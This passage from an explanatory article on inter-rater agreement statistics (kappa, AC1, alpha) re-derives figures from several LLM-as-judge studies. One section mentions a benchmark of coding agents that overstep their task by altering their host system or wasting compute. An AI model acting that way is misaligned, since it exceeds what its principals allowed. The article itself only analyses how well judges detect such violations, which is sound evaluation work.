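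OLMo and Qwen matched slightly less often on tests and specialists (96.24%), but their kappa was 0.375 because they shared some of the rare positives. Liu and colleagues took the low kappa values as evidence that the models disagreed about which answers deserved the label. That interpretation fits the data well. Ranking the pairs by raw agreement alone would have put the less informative pair first.

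*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of coding agents that overstep their task, for example by changing the system they run on or wasting computing resources. To check their judges, the researchers had three people label 200 agent runs and took the majority label as gold. On wasted resources, Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched the gold labels on 98.0% of runs, but its kappa was −0.01. The researchers attribute the kappa values at or below zero largely to the prevalence paradox, since violations of this kind were rare.

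A kappa below zero at 98.0% agreement is possible here only if the judge never flagged a run that the people had flagged. One shared positive among four disagreements would already make kappa positive. If all three judges saw the same 200 runs, their rounded figures in fact fit only one set of counts, with three violations among the 200 runs:

| Judge | Agreement | Kappa | Violations found, of 3 | False alarms |
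|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.0% | −0.01 | 0 | 1 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 93.5% | −0.02 | 0 | 10 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48.0% | 0.01 | 2 | 103 |

The judge with the highest agreement found none of the violations. DeepSeek found two of the three, but it flagged more than half of all runs, so this may be little evidence of skill. Kappa is about the same for all three judges, which is reasonable because none of them showed an ability to pick out wasted resources. Agreement is high despite this because violations are rare. High agreement is therefore not evidence that the judges work, though three violations are too few to show that they don't.

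For changes to the system, the same arithmetic gives one violation in 200 runs, which all three judges missed. Gemini, the researchers' main judge, matched the human gold labels on 92.5% of these runs and raised 14 false alarms. Its labels would give a violation rate of 7%, compared with 0.5% from the human labels.

Prevalence alone cannot explain the low kappa values in this benchmark. Gemini and Claude both judged whether an agent had read the right files, and both were scored against the same gold labels, so prevalence was the same for both. Yet Gemini's kappa was 0.85 at 96.5% agreement, while Claude's was 0.08 at 85.0%.

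#### Corpora with only one class

*Code as a Weapon* (Young and Moody, 2026) used five language models to sort 6,675 malicious prompts into those that ask for working code and those that ask for knowledge. Across all the prompts, mean agreement between the models was 0.904 and Fleiss' kappa was 0.767. But in the four of the eight source corpora that consisted almost entirely of requests for code, mean agreement ranged from 0.850 to 0.989 and Fleiss' kappa from −0.081 to −0.006. In one of these, ASTRA, mean agreement was 0.925, higher than the overall figure, but kappa was −0.020.

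The lowest kappa comes from RedCode, a corpus of 160 prompts. All five judges chose "code" for 100 of these prompts, and exactly one judge dissented on each of the other 60. If those 60 dissenting votes had been spread at random over prompts and judges, about eight prompts would have received two or more, but none did. The slightly negative kappa correctly reflects this lack of overlap. It would be odd to call the panel unreliable for this reason, because at least four of the five judges chose "code" for every prompt.

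Young and Moody treat kappa as uninformative for the four corpora and report mean agreement instead. They have a better case for this than most, because their mixed corpora show that the same judges can tell the two kinds of prompt apart. Kappa was 0.910 on one mixed corpus and 0.664 on the hardest. If they had collected only requests for code, 98.9% agreement would have been just as consistent with five judges who answer "code" to everything.

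Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, used six judges, without gold labels, to answer yes-or-no questions about chatbot responses, such as whether a response was a refusal and whether it was safe. In one set of 300 queries, which asked for advice or decisions in areas such as finance, the chatbot hardly ever refused. The researchers translated the responses into five languages and checked whether each judge gave the same verdict in every version. For refusals, two judges, Command-A and Gemma, had an overlap of 99.89% but a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.00.

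Both figures, 0.00 and 99.89%, result from one deviating verdict in about 1,800. When a table contains only one minority label, alpha is always zero, and without that label it would be undefined. Neither figure shows whether the judge would recognise refusals consistently if there were more of them.

The same paper also reports a near-zero alpha that points to a real dispute. When the six judges rated whether the English responses to those queries were safe, they agreed on 73.8% of comparisons, but alpha was −0.04. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated most of the responses unsafe on the grounds that a chatbot should not give such advice in regulated fields, and the other judges mostly disagreed. When one judge applies a different standard and dissents from the other five, 10 of the 15 pairs still agree, so raw agreement on that item is 67%. On a smaller set of queries about violence and other plainly harmful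 subjects, alpha for safety was 0.60 with 92% raw agreement. Vishnubhotla and colleagues conclude that raw agreement overstates consistency when one label dominates, and they advise reporting it with a chance-corrected figure.

#### Human annotators

The same pattern appears when people check the output of language models. In *Move Fast and Mend Things*, Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) had a language model summarise Reddit posts about AI harms. Two researchers then judged whether each of 100 summaries included the post's main harm. They agreed on 93, but kappa was only 0.190, while AC1 was 0.923. The paper calls kappa "heavily deflated" by prevalence and relies on AC1 and raw agreement as evidence of consistently strong reliability.

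Again, only one table of counts fits the figures. One researcher found three summaries incomplete and the other found six, but they agreed on only one of the eight summaries that either found incomplete. They also agreed on only two of the ten that either found not factual. If the researcher who found three incomplete summaries had approved all 100 without reading them, agreement on completeness would have risen to 94% and AC1 to 0.936, but kappa would have dropped to zero.

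Despite the low kappa, it is plausible that most of the summaries were complete, and the researchers judged that 96% were after settling their disagreements. But the low kappa fairly described how well two people could independently identify the bad ones. For some other labels in the study, kappa was exactly 0.000 because one researcher gave every item the same answer. Those samples contained between 8 and 14 items, and no coefficient could have measured agreement reliably on them.

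The gap is milder in *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues, 2026), which paid 46 annotators to grade search results. One question was whether a document fully resolved the query. Among the yes-or-no answers, 11.8% were yes, kappa was 0.411 and AC1 was 0.846. If this kappa is Fleiss', as the figures suggest, raw agreement was about 0.88, and when one annotator said yes, another did so about 48% of the time, compared with 12% if their answers had been unrelated. Kappa is therefore more informative about whether a "yes" can be trusted than raw agreement, which measures how often two annotators give the same answer. The paper's analysis averages the grades of at least three annotators rather than relying on single answers.

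### Artefact or finding

The argument for calling such values an artefact is that kappa estimates chance agreement from the raters' own marginals. If 99% of items really belong to one class, competent raters will put about 99% of them there. Kappa uses these frequencies to calculate how often the raters would have agreed without reading the items, even though they produced the frequencies by reading them. Most of their correct work is therefore counted as expected agreement. Kappa also depends on the mix of classes in the items, which is set by whoever assembled them. It seems wrong that the score of the judge with 90% sensitivity and specificity should range from 0.80 to 0.14 when its abilities stay the same.

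Skew lowers kappa only when the judge makes errors. A judge that makes none has a kappa of 1 at any prevalence, provided that both classes occur. The more skewed the classes are, the more each error lowers kappa. To reach a kappa of 0.80 when 1% of responses are violations, a judge can make only about four errors in 1,000 responses, compared with 100 in an evenly split set. This standard is harsh but not arbitrary, because a judge that makes 100 errors could miss all ten violations, while one that makes four would catch at least six.

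In *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa* (2023), Werner Vach and Oke Gerke made a related case against replacing kappa. They pointed out that kappa compares observed agreement with an expected rate of agreement, while AC1 in effect compares it with an expected rate of disagreement. As described above, Gwet's term is the complement of Scott's. For a fixed rate of agreement, AC1 therefore rises as one label becomes more common, while kappa falls. When two raters' labels are unrelated, kappa is 0, but AC1 can be positive or negative.

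In the running example, a judge that flagged as many responses as Judge A, but at random, would have an expected kappa of 0 and an AC1 of about 0.68. Many papers apply a verbal scale to kappa on which 0.68 is "substantial" agreement, but Vach and Gerke warned specifically against using that scale for AC1.

The best evidence on the other side comes from an experiment by Xinshu Zhao and colleagues, reported in *Interrater reliability estimators tested against true interrater reliabilities* (2022). They objected that most arguments about these coefficients concern formulas rather than how raters behave. Across 384 sessions, in each of which two raters labelled 100 items, they varied the number of categories, the skew of the distribution and the difficulty of the task. They then compared seven indices with the observed reliability, meaning agreement that did not come from random rating.

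Uncorrected percent agreement predicted reliability best, with an r² of 0.84, but overestimated it by 13 percentage points on average. Kappa, Scott's pi and Krippendorff's alpha did worst, with an r² of about 0.31, and underestimated reliability by more than 31 points. AC1 was the second-best predictor and came closest to the true values on average. Zhao and colleagues attributed the result to kappa, pi and alpha assuming that raters label at random as much as they can, whereas real raters guess reluctantly, when an item is too hard for them. The correction should then depend on item difficulty, which none of the indices measures.

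The experiment seriously undermines the claim that kappa estimates how much of the agreement between two conscientious people is luck. It matters much less for using kappa to score judges. Zhao and colleagues' definition of reliability includes every match that nobody produced by guessing. A judge that always answers "no violation" never guesses, so all 917 of its matches in the running example would count. But someone validating a judge wants to know whether its labels vary with the gold labels, and AC1's success at a different task is no reason to prefer it for this one. The experiment also gives little reason to prefer AC1 to plain agreement, which predicted reliability better and needs no model of guessing.

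The low values are mostly correct, but they measure something narrower than many readers assume. A kappa near zero means that the two sets of labels agree little more than would be expected by chance from the label frequencies, but it doesn't show why. Llama's kappa was zero because the model gave almost every answer the same label. Claude Sonnet 4.5 missed all three violations it had to find, which is weaker evidence than missing thirty would be. The screening model of Yamoah and colleagues found 91% of the relevant studies, but its kappa was 0.045 because it also raised more than a thousand false alarms, far more than its correct flags.

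PABAK and AC1 do not distinguish these cases either, since both are high for two of them and for a classifier that does nothing. In a companion paper from 1990, Cicchetti and Feinstein suggested the simpler remedy of reporting agreement on positive and negative labels separately. For the Reddit summaries, this gives 0.22 for "incomplete" and 0.96 for "complete", which explains both the high overall agreement and the low kappa.

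## What happens to kappa when the label set changes

Kappa depends on the number of labels as well as on how common each one is. Suppose a task has k labels and each is the gold label for the same share of items. Cohen's formula then multiplies each of the judge's label shares by 1/k. Because those shares add up to one, expected agreement is 1/k, however unevenly the judge uses the labels. Kappa then depends only on accuracy and k:

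kappa = 1 − (1 − accuracy) × k / (k − 1)

| Equally common labels | Expected agreement | Kappa at an accuracy of 0.85 | Accuracy needed for a kappa of 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.700 | 0.850 |
| 3 | 0.333 | 0.775 | 0.800 |
| 4 | 0.250 | 0.800 | 0.775 |
| 10 | 0.100 | 0.833 | 0.730 |

With more labels, fewer matches happen by chance, so the same accuracy gives a higher kappa. Kappa is lower than accuracy by (1 − accuracy) / (k − 1), where k is the number of labels. At an accuracy of 0.85, the difference is 0.15 with two labels and less than 0.02 with ten.

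Skew can also lower kappa less when there are many labels. In *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026), a classifier sorted chatbot messages into twelve kinds of health request, such as symptom questions and medical paperwork. One of the researchers labelled 100 of the messages without seeing the classifier's answers and agreed with it on 82%. Some kinds of request were much more common than others, which raised expected agreement from 0.083, the value for twelve equally common labels, to 0.17. At 82% agreement, that increase lowers kappa only from 0.80 to 0.78.

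Finer labels also give a judge more ways to be wrong, so accuracy usually falls along with expected agreement. Whether kappa rises or falls depends on which labels the judge confuses.

### Rescaling accuracy by the guess rate

Leaderboards that combine several multiple-choice tests have to deal with different numbers of options, since a guesser gets half the answers right with two options and a tenth with ten. Some leaderboards therefore rescale each accuracy before averaging:

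rescaled accuracy = (accuracy − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

Guessing then scores 0 on average. The formula is Bennett's S, which equals kappa if each option is correct equally often.

Rescaling doesn't change the order of the models on a single test, but it can change the order of their averages across tests, because an extra point of accuracy adds 2 points to the rescaled score on a two-option test and only 1.1 on a ten-option test. Suppose one model scores 0.80 with two options and 0.60 with ten, and another scores 0.70 and 0.72. The second model has the higher average accuracy, 0.71 against 0.70, but after rescaling the first has the higher average, 0.58 against 0.54.

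The guess rate is too low a baseline if some options are correct more often than others. If C is the right answer to 40% of four-option questions, a model that always answers C gets a rescaled score of 0.20 and a kappa of 0. Test designers can prevent this by shuffling the options, because the letters are arbitrary. Shuffling cannot balance labels with fixed meanings, such as "violation" and "no violation", which is why S was so high for the classifier that never flags anything.

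### Merging labels

Suppose a judge sorts 300 customer messages into "billing", "delivery" and "other", with 100 gold labels of each kind.

| Gold label | Judge: billing | Judge: delivery | Judge: other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing | 80 | 0 | 20 |
| Delivery | 0 | 80 | 20 |
| Other | 10 | 10 | 80 |

Accuracy is 0.80 and kappa is 0.70. The judge never confuses billing with delivery, and all its errors involve "other". Merging two of the labels has quite different effects depending on which two they are:

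| Labels after merging | Accuracy | Expected agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing / delivery / other | 0.80 | 0.333 | 0.70 |
| Billing or delivery / other | 0.80 | 0.533 | 0.57 |
| Billing / delivery or other | 0.90 | 0.567 | 0.77 |

Accuracy can't fall when labels are merged, because two labels that matched before still match. Kappa falls in the second row because the merger removes a distinction that the judge always got right. In the third row, the merger removes 30 of the judge's 60 errors, and kappa rises.

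The rule is easiest to see from 1 − kappa, the ratio of observed to expected errors. The original table has 60 errors and chance would produce 200, so the ratio is 0.30 and kappa is 0.70. Chance would produce 60 confusions between billing and delivery, but the judge made none. Merging these two labels therefore leaves all 60 observed errors but lowers the expected errors to 140, so the ratio rises to 0.43 and kappa falls to 0.57. Chance would produce 70 confusions between delivery and "other", and the judge made 30. Merging those two labels instead leaves 30 observed errors and 130 expected, so the ratio falls to 0.23 and kappa rises to 0.77.

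Merging two labels raises kappa if the judge confuses them more, relative to chance, than it confuses labels overall, and lowers kappa if it confuses them less. Warrens (2010) adapts this condition from a 1986 result by Schouten and uses it to prove the claim in the paper's title, *Cohen's kappa can always be increased and decreased by combining categories*. The overall ratio of observed to chance confusion is a weighted average of the ratios for the separate pairs of labels, so some pair must lie above it and another below it, unless every pair has the same ratio, in which case no merger changes kappa. This would happen, for instance, if a judge knew the answer to some items and labelled the rest at random in the gold proportions.

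Warrens applies the result to an example from Cohen's 1960 paper, in which the mothers and fathers of 200 children chose which of three personality types best described their oldest child.

| Types merged | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.492 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.82 | 0.308 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.80 | 0.524 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.78 | 0.560 |

The merger that raises raw agreement the most is the only one that lowers kappa. Repeated mergers can have larger effects. Warrens also uses a table of occupational status for 3,500 British fathers and sons, which has five classes and a kappa of 0.182. When the classes are reduced to two, one sequence of mergers gives a kappa of 0.406 and another gives −0.282.

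Anyone who chooses a merger after seeing the confusion matrix can therefore nearly always report a higher kappa. Warrens advises against merging categories on statistical criteria alone, because the merged categories may be more reliable but not make sense. Still, a rise in kappa after a merger can indicate that people or models find two labels hard to tell apart. In *When Less Is More* (2026), a model sorted 1,000 workplace queries into clearly work-related, weakly work-related and personal, with a kappa of 0.815 against the majority label of three people. Most disagreements were between neighbouring categories, especially the two work-related ones. Merging those two would probably raise kappa, unless they are so common that chance alone would produce as large a share of disagreements between them. It would also remove a distinction that the researchers may need.

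A less destructive way to find the weak labels is to compute a kappa for each label against all the others. For the customer messages, this gives 0.77 for billing, 0.77 for delivery and 0.57 for "other". Weighted by their expected number of errors, the three values average to the overall 0.70. Warrens studies this kind of relation between kappa and the kappas of collapsed tables in *Cohen's Kappa is a Weighted Average* (2011).

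Bennett's S also changes when labels are merged, though for a slightly different reason. For the customer messages, S starts at 0.70, falls to 0.60 if billing and delivery are merged, and rises to 0.80 if delivery and "other" are merged instead. It falls in the first case only because the label list gets shorter while accuracy stays the same. *The effect of combining categories on Bennett, Alpert and Goldstein's S* (2012) proves that at least one merger always raises S, and that S rises when raters often disagreed over the merged categories.

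### Unused labels, refusals and invalid outputs

A label that neither side uses has no effect on Cohen's kappa, because it adds zero to both observed and expected agreement. S does change, because its formula includes the number of available labels, used or not. If the two safety judges had been offered a third label, "unsure", and had never chosen it, Judge A's kappa would still be 0.379, but its S would rise from 0.694 to 0.771, and adding more unused labels would raise it further.

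An unused label can change weighted kappa. By default, scikit-learn's kappa function builds its table only from labels that occur in at least one of its two inputs, and its weights depend on each label's position in that table. If a scale runs from 1 to 5 and neither input contains a 3, the function treats 2 and 4 as neighbours. Passing the full list of grades avoids this. If the list omits a grade, the function leaves out every item that has that grade in either input.

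Language models also produce outputs that the gold labels cannot contain. They refuse to answer, or write something that a program can't read as a label. Suppose Judge A had refused to label 50 of the 196 responses it flagged, 20 of them violations and 30 acceptable. There are at least four ways to score it:

| Treatment of the 50 refusals | Items scored | Accuracy | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as flags | 1,000 | 0.847 | 0.379 |
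| Drop them | 950 | 0.871 | 0.351 |
| Keep them as a third label | 1,000 | 0.827 | 0.310 |
| Count them as "no violation" | 1,000 | 0.857 | 0.302 |

Dropping the refusals gives the highest accuracy, because Judge A had wrongly flagged 30 of the 50. Counting them as flags gives the highest kappa, because refused responses are more likely to be violations (40%, compared with 8.3% of all responses). Treating them as a third label makes every refusal an error, since no gold label can match it. The right choice depends on what happens to a refused item in use. A refusal works like a flag if the system sends the item to a person for review, and like "no violation" if the system lets it through.

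Readers can easily overlook that a published kappa excludes some items. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) checked labels for 362 exchanges between paid research participants and ChatGPT. Kappa was 0.875 for four types of participant response, but only on the 214 exchanges where both raters thought one of the types applied. For three response formats, it was 0.821 on 218 exchanges. Both values exclude any exchange that only one rater considered classifiable. The study reports separate kappas for related earlier decisions, such as 0.835 for whether an exchange contained an actionable request. Readers need both kinds of figure, because a classifier could distinguish the types well where both raters use them but still be wrong about which exchanges the types apply to.

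### Ties between two responses

When a judge compares two responses, the usual labels are "first is better", "second is better" and "tie". Researchers treat ties differently, and this choice can matter more than the correction for chance.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) measured GPT-4's agreement with human experts both with and without ties. People and models compared pairs of answers to the 80 two-turn questions in MT-Bench. On the first turn, GPT-4 agreed with the experts on 66% of 1,343 votes when ties counted as a label. These ties included cases where GPT-4 changed its verdict after the researchers swapped the order of the answers. Excluding votes where either GPT-4 or the expert had a tie raised agreement to 85% but left only 859 votes. The percentages imply that GPT-4 and the experts agreed on only about a third of the 484 excluded votes.

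Rescaling by the guess rate does not remove the difference. Agreement of 66% with three labels becomes 0.49, and 85% with two labels becomes 0.70. The judge seems to do better without ties because the remaining comparisons are easier.

Dropping ties can also hide differences between judges. The same researchers compared three models with votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors choose between two anonymous chatbots:

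| Judge | Agreement with ties | Agreement without ties | Votes left without ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 64% | 87% | 1,944 of 3,066 |
| GPT-3.5 | 54% | 83% | 1,567 of 3,061 |
| Claude | 53% | 84% | 1,475 of 3,062 |

Without ties, the judges are within four points of one another. But GPT-4 gave a usable verdict more often, partly because swapping the answers changed its verdict less often. Agreement on non-tied votes does not reflect this difference.

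Other judges call too few ties. In *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025), GPT-4.1 called a tie on only 4.25% of single-turn queries. It chose the same winner as people 2,298 times and the opposite winner 1,102 times. A second method, which compared responses by the key facts they contained, chose the same winner as people 1,862 times and the opposite winner 817 times. When both the method and people chose a winner, GPT-4.1 agreed with people 68% of the time and the fact-based method 70%, so GPT-4.1 had more matches because it chose a winner more often.

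The most lenient way to handle ties is to count them as agreement with any verdict. *Single- vs. Dual-Prompt Dialogue Generation with LLMs for Job Interviews* (2025) had two judges compare simulated interviews. GPT-4o called a tie in 32% of cases and Llama 3.3 in 17%. Across six comparisons, the judges gave the same verdict between 30.5% and 76.5% of the time. Counting ties as agreement raised the range to between 86.5% and 99%, and the comparison with the lowest strict agreement went from 30.5% to 86.5%. The lenient figures show that the judges seldom chose opposite winners, but they are almost useless as a measure of agreement, since a judge that always called a tie would score 100% with any partner.

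### A gap of 40 points on MT-Bench

The treatment of ties probably also explains a result in *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026), which tested 21 judges from nine providers on three benchmarks and collected about 541,000 judgments. On MT-Bench, every judge's exact match, the share of its verdicts that matched the human label, was 33.8 to 41.3 points higher than its kappa. Norman and colleagues call this gap "kappa deflation" and attribute it to chance correction on a balanced set of three labels, for which expected agreement is about one third. They write that 85% agreement on MT-Bench corresponds to a kappa of about 0.48.

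That explanation does not fit the formula. Gemini 3.1 Pro had an exact match of 0.849. With an expected agreement of one third, its kappa would be (0.849 − 0.333) / 0.667 = 0.77, but the reported value is 0.511. A kappa of 0.511 would require an expected agreement of 0.69, which is impossible with three equally common gold labels.

The same check works for all three benchmarks. Averaging the published results over the 21 judges gives:

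| Benchmark | Labels assumed | Mean exact match | Gap expected with balanced labels | Mean gap reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 3 | 0.831 | 8.5 points | 38.6 points |
| JudgeBench | 2 | 0.791 | 20.9 points | 23.7 points |
| RewardBench | 2 | 0.912 | 8.8 points | 10.2 points |

The formula comes close on JudgeBench, which has 350 pairs of answers with an objectively correct choice, and on RewardBench, which has 2,981 pairs of a preferred and a rejected response. It is far off only on MT-Bench. The order of the judges also contradicts the proposed explanation, because with balanced gold labels, a judge with a higher exact match must also have a higher kappa. On MT-Bench, Claude Sonnet 4 had a higher exact match than Llama 3.3 70B (0.843 against 0.841) but a lower kappa (0.440 against 0.465).

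The gap between exact match and kappa probably comes from how exact match is defined. Norman and colleagues exclude comparisons that people labelled as ties from exact match, but don't mention doing so for kappa. If kappa covers all 2,391 comparisons and exact match only the non-tied ones, the two figures describe different items, and much of the gap is unrelated to chance agreement. This is an inference, but the figures are consistent with it. A judge that matched 84.9% of the non-tied labels, chose each position equally often and never called a tie would have a kappa of 0.51 if about 15% of the human labels were ties. GPT-4's 2023 result is also consistent, since 66% agreement with ties included rescales to 0.49, near the top of the range that Norman and colleagues report. They plan to release every individual verdict, which would settle the question.

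Computing kappa and exact match on only the non-tied comparisons would leave an average gap of at most about 17 points, if people preferred the first and second answers equally often. More than half of the reported gap would then come from ties. Norman and colleagues' advice to report kappa next to exact match is still sound, but their figures are weak evidence that chance inflates agreement by 34 to 41 points. The figures may be better evidence that judges and people agree poorly on which answers are equally good.

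Ties may also have affected how the judges ranked. By kappa, Llama 3.3 70B ranked 5th on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench, while Minimax M2.7 ranked 17th and 5th. Norman and colleagues explain such shifts by noting that MT-Bench measures preference while JudgeBench measures correctness, and that MT-Bench separates the judges poorly. Kappa ranged only from 0.376 to 0.511 on MT-Bench, compared with 0.271 to 0.875 on JudgeBench. If kappa on MT-Bench includes ties, a judge's rank there also depends on how readily it declares a tie.

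#### When the correct answer always comes first

Before Norman and colleagues changed their set-up, kappa on RewardBench was 0 for every judge, because the standard data-loading program put the preferred response first in every pair. When every gold label is "first", observed agreement equals expected agreement, as it does for a constant classifier. A judge that picks the better response 95% of the time therefore gets the same kappa as one that picks at random.

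Randomising the order of each pair solved the problem, and kappa then ranged from 0.616 to 0.898. Accuracy also needs this randomisation, because if the correct response always came first, a judge that always picked the first response would score 100%. Qwen 3 8B showed a position bias on MT-Bench, where it favoured one position in about 69% of its verdicts even though each pair appeared in both orders. It was also consistent, with a reliability of 0.992 when it judged the same items again.

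### Coarser and finer labels for the same task

Studies that score the same items at two levels of detail give the clearest evidence of how much label detail matters. *The StudyChat Dataset* (2025) contains conversations between students and ChatGPT during a course on artificial intelligence. Annotators gave each student message a broad label for its purpose, then a more specific one.

| Labels compared | Kappa, broad labels | Kappa, specific labels |
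|---|---|---|
| Two annotators, after refining the scheme together | 0.910 | 0.788 |
| Four annotators on the same messages | 0.740 | 0.575 |
| Four annotators on new messages | 0.578 | 0.538 |
| Language model and annotators on new messages | 0.582 | 0.493 |

Kappa is lower for the specific labels in every row because the extra errors outweigh the drop in expected agreement that a longer label list should bring. The model agrees with the annotators as well as they agree with one another on the broad labels, but on the specific labels its kappa is about 0.045 lower than theirs. The researchers describe both results as on par with human agreement, which is a little generous for the specific labels.

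The drop from the first row to the third is larger than most differences between broad and specific labels. The first two annotators had revised the instructions to resolve their disagreements on those messages, so their kappa of 0.910 was a poor guide to how well the scheme would work on new messages.

Search engine evaluation shows a similar pattern. Assessors either mark a document as relevant or not, or grade its relevance on a scale, often with four grades. *Benchmarking LLM-based Relevance Judgment Methods* (Arabzadeh and Clarke, 2025) reviews earlier comparisons between language models and human assessors. Upadhyay and colleagues found kappas between 0.4 and 0.5 for binary relevance and between 0.3 and 0.4 for four grades. In another experiment, seven research groups used their own prompts and tools to grade the same documents on a four-point scale. No submission reached a kappa above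 0.45, and all but one were below 0.4. An earlier study of binary labels found kappas from 0.07 to 0.49, so using only two labels does not guarantee high agreement. Two human assessors can exceed 0.5 on binary relevance.

Some of the disagreement is about where one grade ends and the next begins. In three years of data from TREC, a series of shared tests for search systems, people labelled 17,376 documents as not relevant, while the model labelled 14,961 that way. People gave the highest grade to 2,429 documents, and the model gave it to 3,063. A model that is consistently one grade too generous will have a low kappa on four grades, even if it puts the documents in nearly the same order as people do. This is one reason labels with a modest kappa can still produce similar rankings of search systems.

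Linearly weighted kappa counts a one-grade difference as a partial disagreement, whereas plain kappa on four grades counts it as a full one and binary kappa ignores it unless it crosses the cut-off. A four-grade scale has three possible cut-offs, each of which gives a binary table. Warrens (2011) proved in *Cohen's linearly weighted kappa is a weighted average of 2x2 kappas* that the linearly weighted value is a weighted average of the kappas for these tables. Reporting the three binary kappas separately would show whether a model has trouble recognising relevant documents at all or only separating good ones from perfect ones.

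Studies of how people use chatbots often classify with detailed labels and report results for broader groups. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) used a language model to classify a large sample of conversations. According to forklightning, the newsletter of their co-author David Deming, the model assigned each message to one of 24 topics, which they combined into six groups. They also mapped messages to 332 work activities and combined these into 41. According to Thoughtful Technologist's blog post of the same name, the validation used 149 conversations, and kappa between human annotators was 0.46 for conversation topics and 0.13 for the quality of the interaction.

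A kappa of 0.46 for topics would be a serious problem for some of the study's results and a minor one for others. If annotators confuse tutoring with how-to advice, the error disappears in the six-group results, because both topics belong to "practical guidance". If they confuse how-to advice with a search for specific information, the error remains, because the search topic belongs to "seeking information". A claim about the six groups therefore needs a kappa computed after combining the topics into those groups, while a claim about tutoring needs a kappa for that topic alone.

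## Scoring items that can carry several labels

Many texts fit more than one category. *Inter-Coder Agreement in One-to-Many Classification* (Kirilenko and Stepchenkova, 2016) gives the example of a travel-forum question about the cost of a hotel, which belongs under both "accommodations" and "price". A coder allowed only one label has to choose more or less arbitrarily. Allowing both labels solves that problem, but Cohen's formula then no longer applies.

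The formula for kappa assumes that each side's label shares add up to 1. If both sides give every item the same two labels, each label has a share of 1 on each side, and the products add up to an expected agreement of 2, even though agreement can't exceed 1. It is also unclear whether the two sides match if the gold labels are "accommodations" and "price" and the judge assigns only "price". Evaluators avoid these problems by splitting the task into yes-or-no decisions, one for each item and label, or by comparing whole sets of labels.

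### Fifty labels, two per item

Suppose a judge must decide which of 50 topics apply to each of 1,000 news articles, and each article has two gold labels. The judge makes 50,000 yes-or-no decisions, of which 2,000 should be "yes". If it assigns no topics, it gets the other 48,000 right, for an accuracy of 96%. Its pooled kappa, computed over all 50,000 decisions together, is 0.

Pooled kappa works less well if some topics are much more common than others. Suppose half the articles are labeled "politics" and the other half "business", and each article also has one of 48 narrower topics, with each topic applying to about 21 articles. One judge ignores the articles and assigns both "politics" and "business" to every one. Another reads each article and assigns it one narrower topic, correctly 60% of the time, but never uses the two common labels.

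| Judge | Decisions correct | Micro-F1 | Macro-F1 | Pooled kappa | Average of the 50 kappas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assigns nothing | 96.0% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always "politics" and "business" | 96.0% | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.48 | 0 |
| One narrower topic per article | 96.4% | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.38 | 0.57 |

Micro-F1 computes F1 from the pooled decisions, and macro-F1 averages the F1 of each label. The judge that ignores the articles has 1,000 true positives, 1,000 false positives and 1,000 false negatives, which gives a micro-F1 of 0.50. Its expected agreement over the pooled decisions is 0.04² + 0.96² = 0.923, so its pooled kappa is (0.960 − 0.923) / (1 − 0.923) = 0.48. Both scores are higher than those of the judge that reads the articles, even though the judge that ignores them has a kappa of 0 for every label, because it gives each label either to all the articles or to none.

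A real model came close to this behaviour on Reuters news stories. *Discrete Diffusion Language Models Are Training-Free Multi-Label Classifiers* (2026) reports that one version of its method always predicted "earn", a very common topic, as its first label. That version had a micro-F1 of 41.6% and a macro-F1 of only 10.9%. Checking each label separately raised macro-F1 to 38.2% and left micro-F1 almost unchanged.

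### Where the extra credit comes from

Pooled kappa is misleading in the example because it uses one overall rate of "yes" for each side. Its baseline therefore assumes that a random judge is equally likely to assign "politics" and a topic that applies to 21 articles. A judge that assigns common labels more often than rare ones will beat that baseline, even if it ignores what the articles say.

Moons and Vandervieren (2025), in *Measuring agreement among several raters*, describe an alternative by De Vries and colleagues. It computes observed and expected agreement for each label, averages each of the two over the labels, and puts the averages into Cohen's formula. Its authors also called it pooled kappa, so the name *De Vries kappa* is used here to keep the two apart. Observed agreement is the same as before. The expected agreements differ by an exact amount:

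De Vries expected agreement = pooled expected agreement + 2 × covariance of the two sides' label frequencies

The covariance is positive if the labels the judge uses most often are also the most common in the gold set. For the judge that always answers "politics" and "business", this term raises expected agreement by 0.037, from 0.923 to 0.960. Expected agreement then equals observed agreement, so De Vries kappa is 0. The judge that reads the articles has a kappa of 0.39.

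De Vries kappa is a weighted average of the kappas for the separate labels, so it cannot be positive when all of them are zero. Menzner and Leidner (2026), in *Multi-Label Agreement*, prove this for a version that uses Scott's model of chance. Each label's weight is the disagreement expected by chance on that label, which is largest for labels that apply to about half the items. "Politics" therefore counts about twelve times as much as one of the narrower topics, which is why the judge that reads the items gets only 0.39 on De Vries kappa but 0.57 on the plain average. Moons and Vandervieren derive the same kind of average for any number of raters and let researchers add their own weights for labels that matter more.

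Kappa is undefined for a label that nobody uses, so the plain average depends on how such labels are counted. Suppose a judge has a kappa of 0.60 on each of 40 labels, and neither side uses the other ten. The average is 0.60 if the ten are left out, 0.48 if they count as 0 and 0.68 if they count as perfect agreement. In De Vries kappa, unused labels have a weight of zero. Moons and Vandervieren cite a simulation by De Vries and colleagues in which De Vries kappa was almost always closer to the true kappa than the plain average was.

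If one side uses a label and the other never does, kappa for that label is 0, not undefined. *Grounded Deliberations Help Multi-Robot Teams Collaborate on High-Stakes Tasks* (2026), in which two judges identified the causes of failures in robot teams, reports only raw agreement both when kappa is undefined and when it is 0 for this reason. Omitting the zeros is harmless in a table that lists each label separately, but it would make an average kappa too high.

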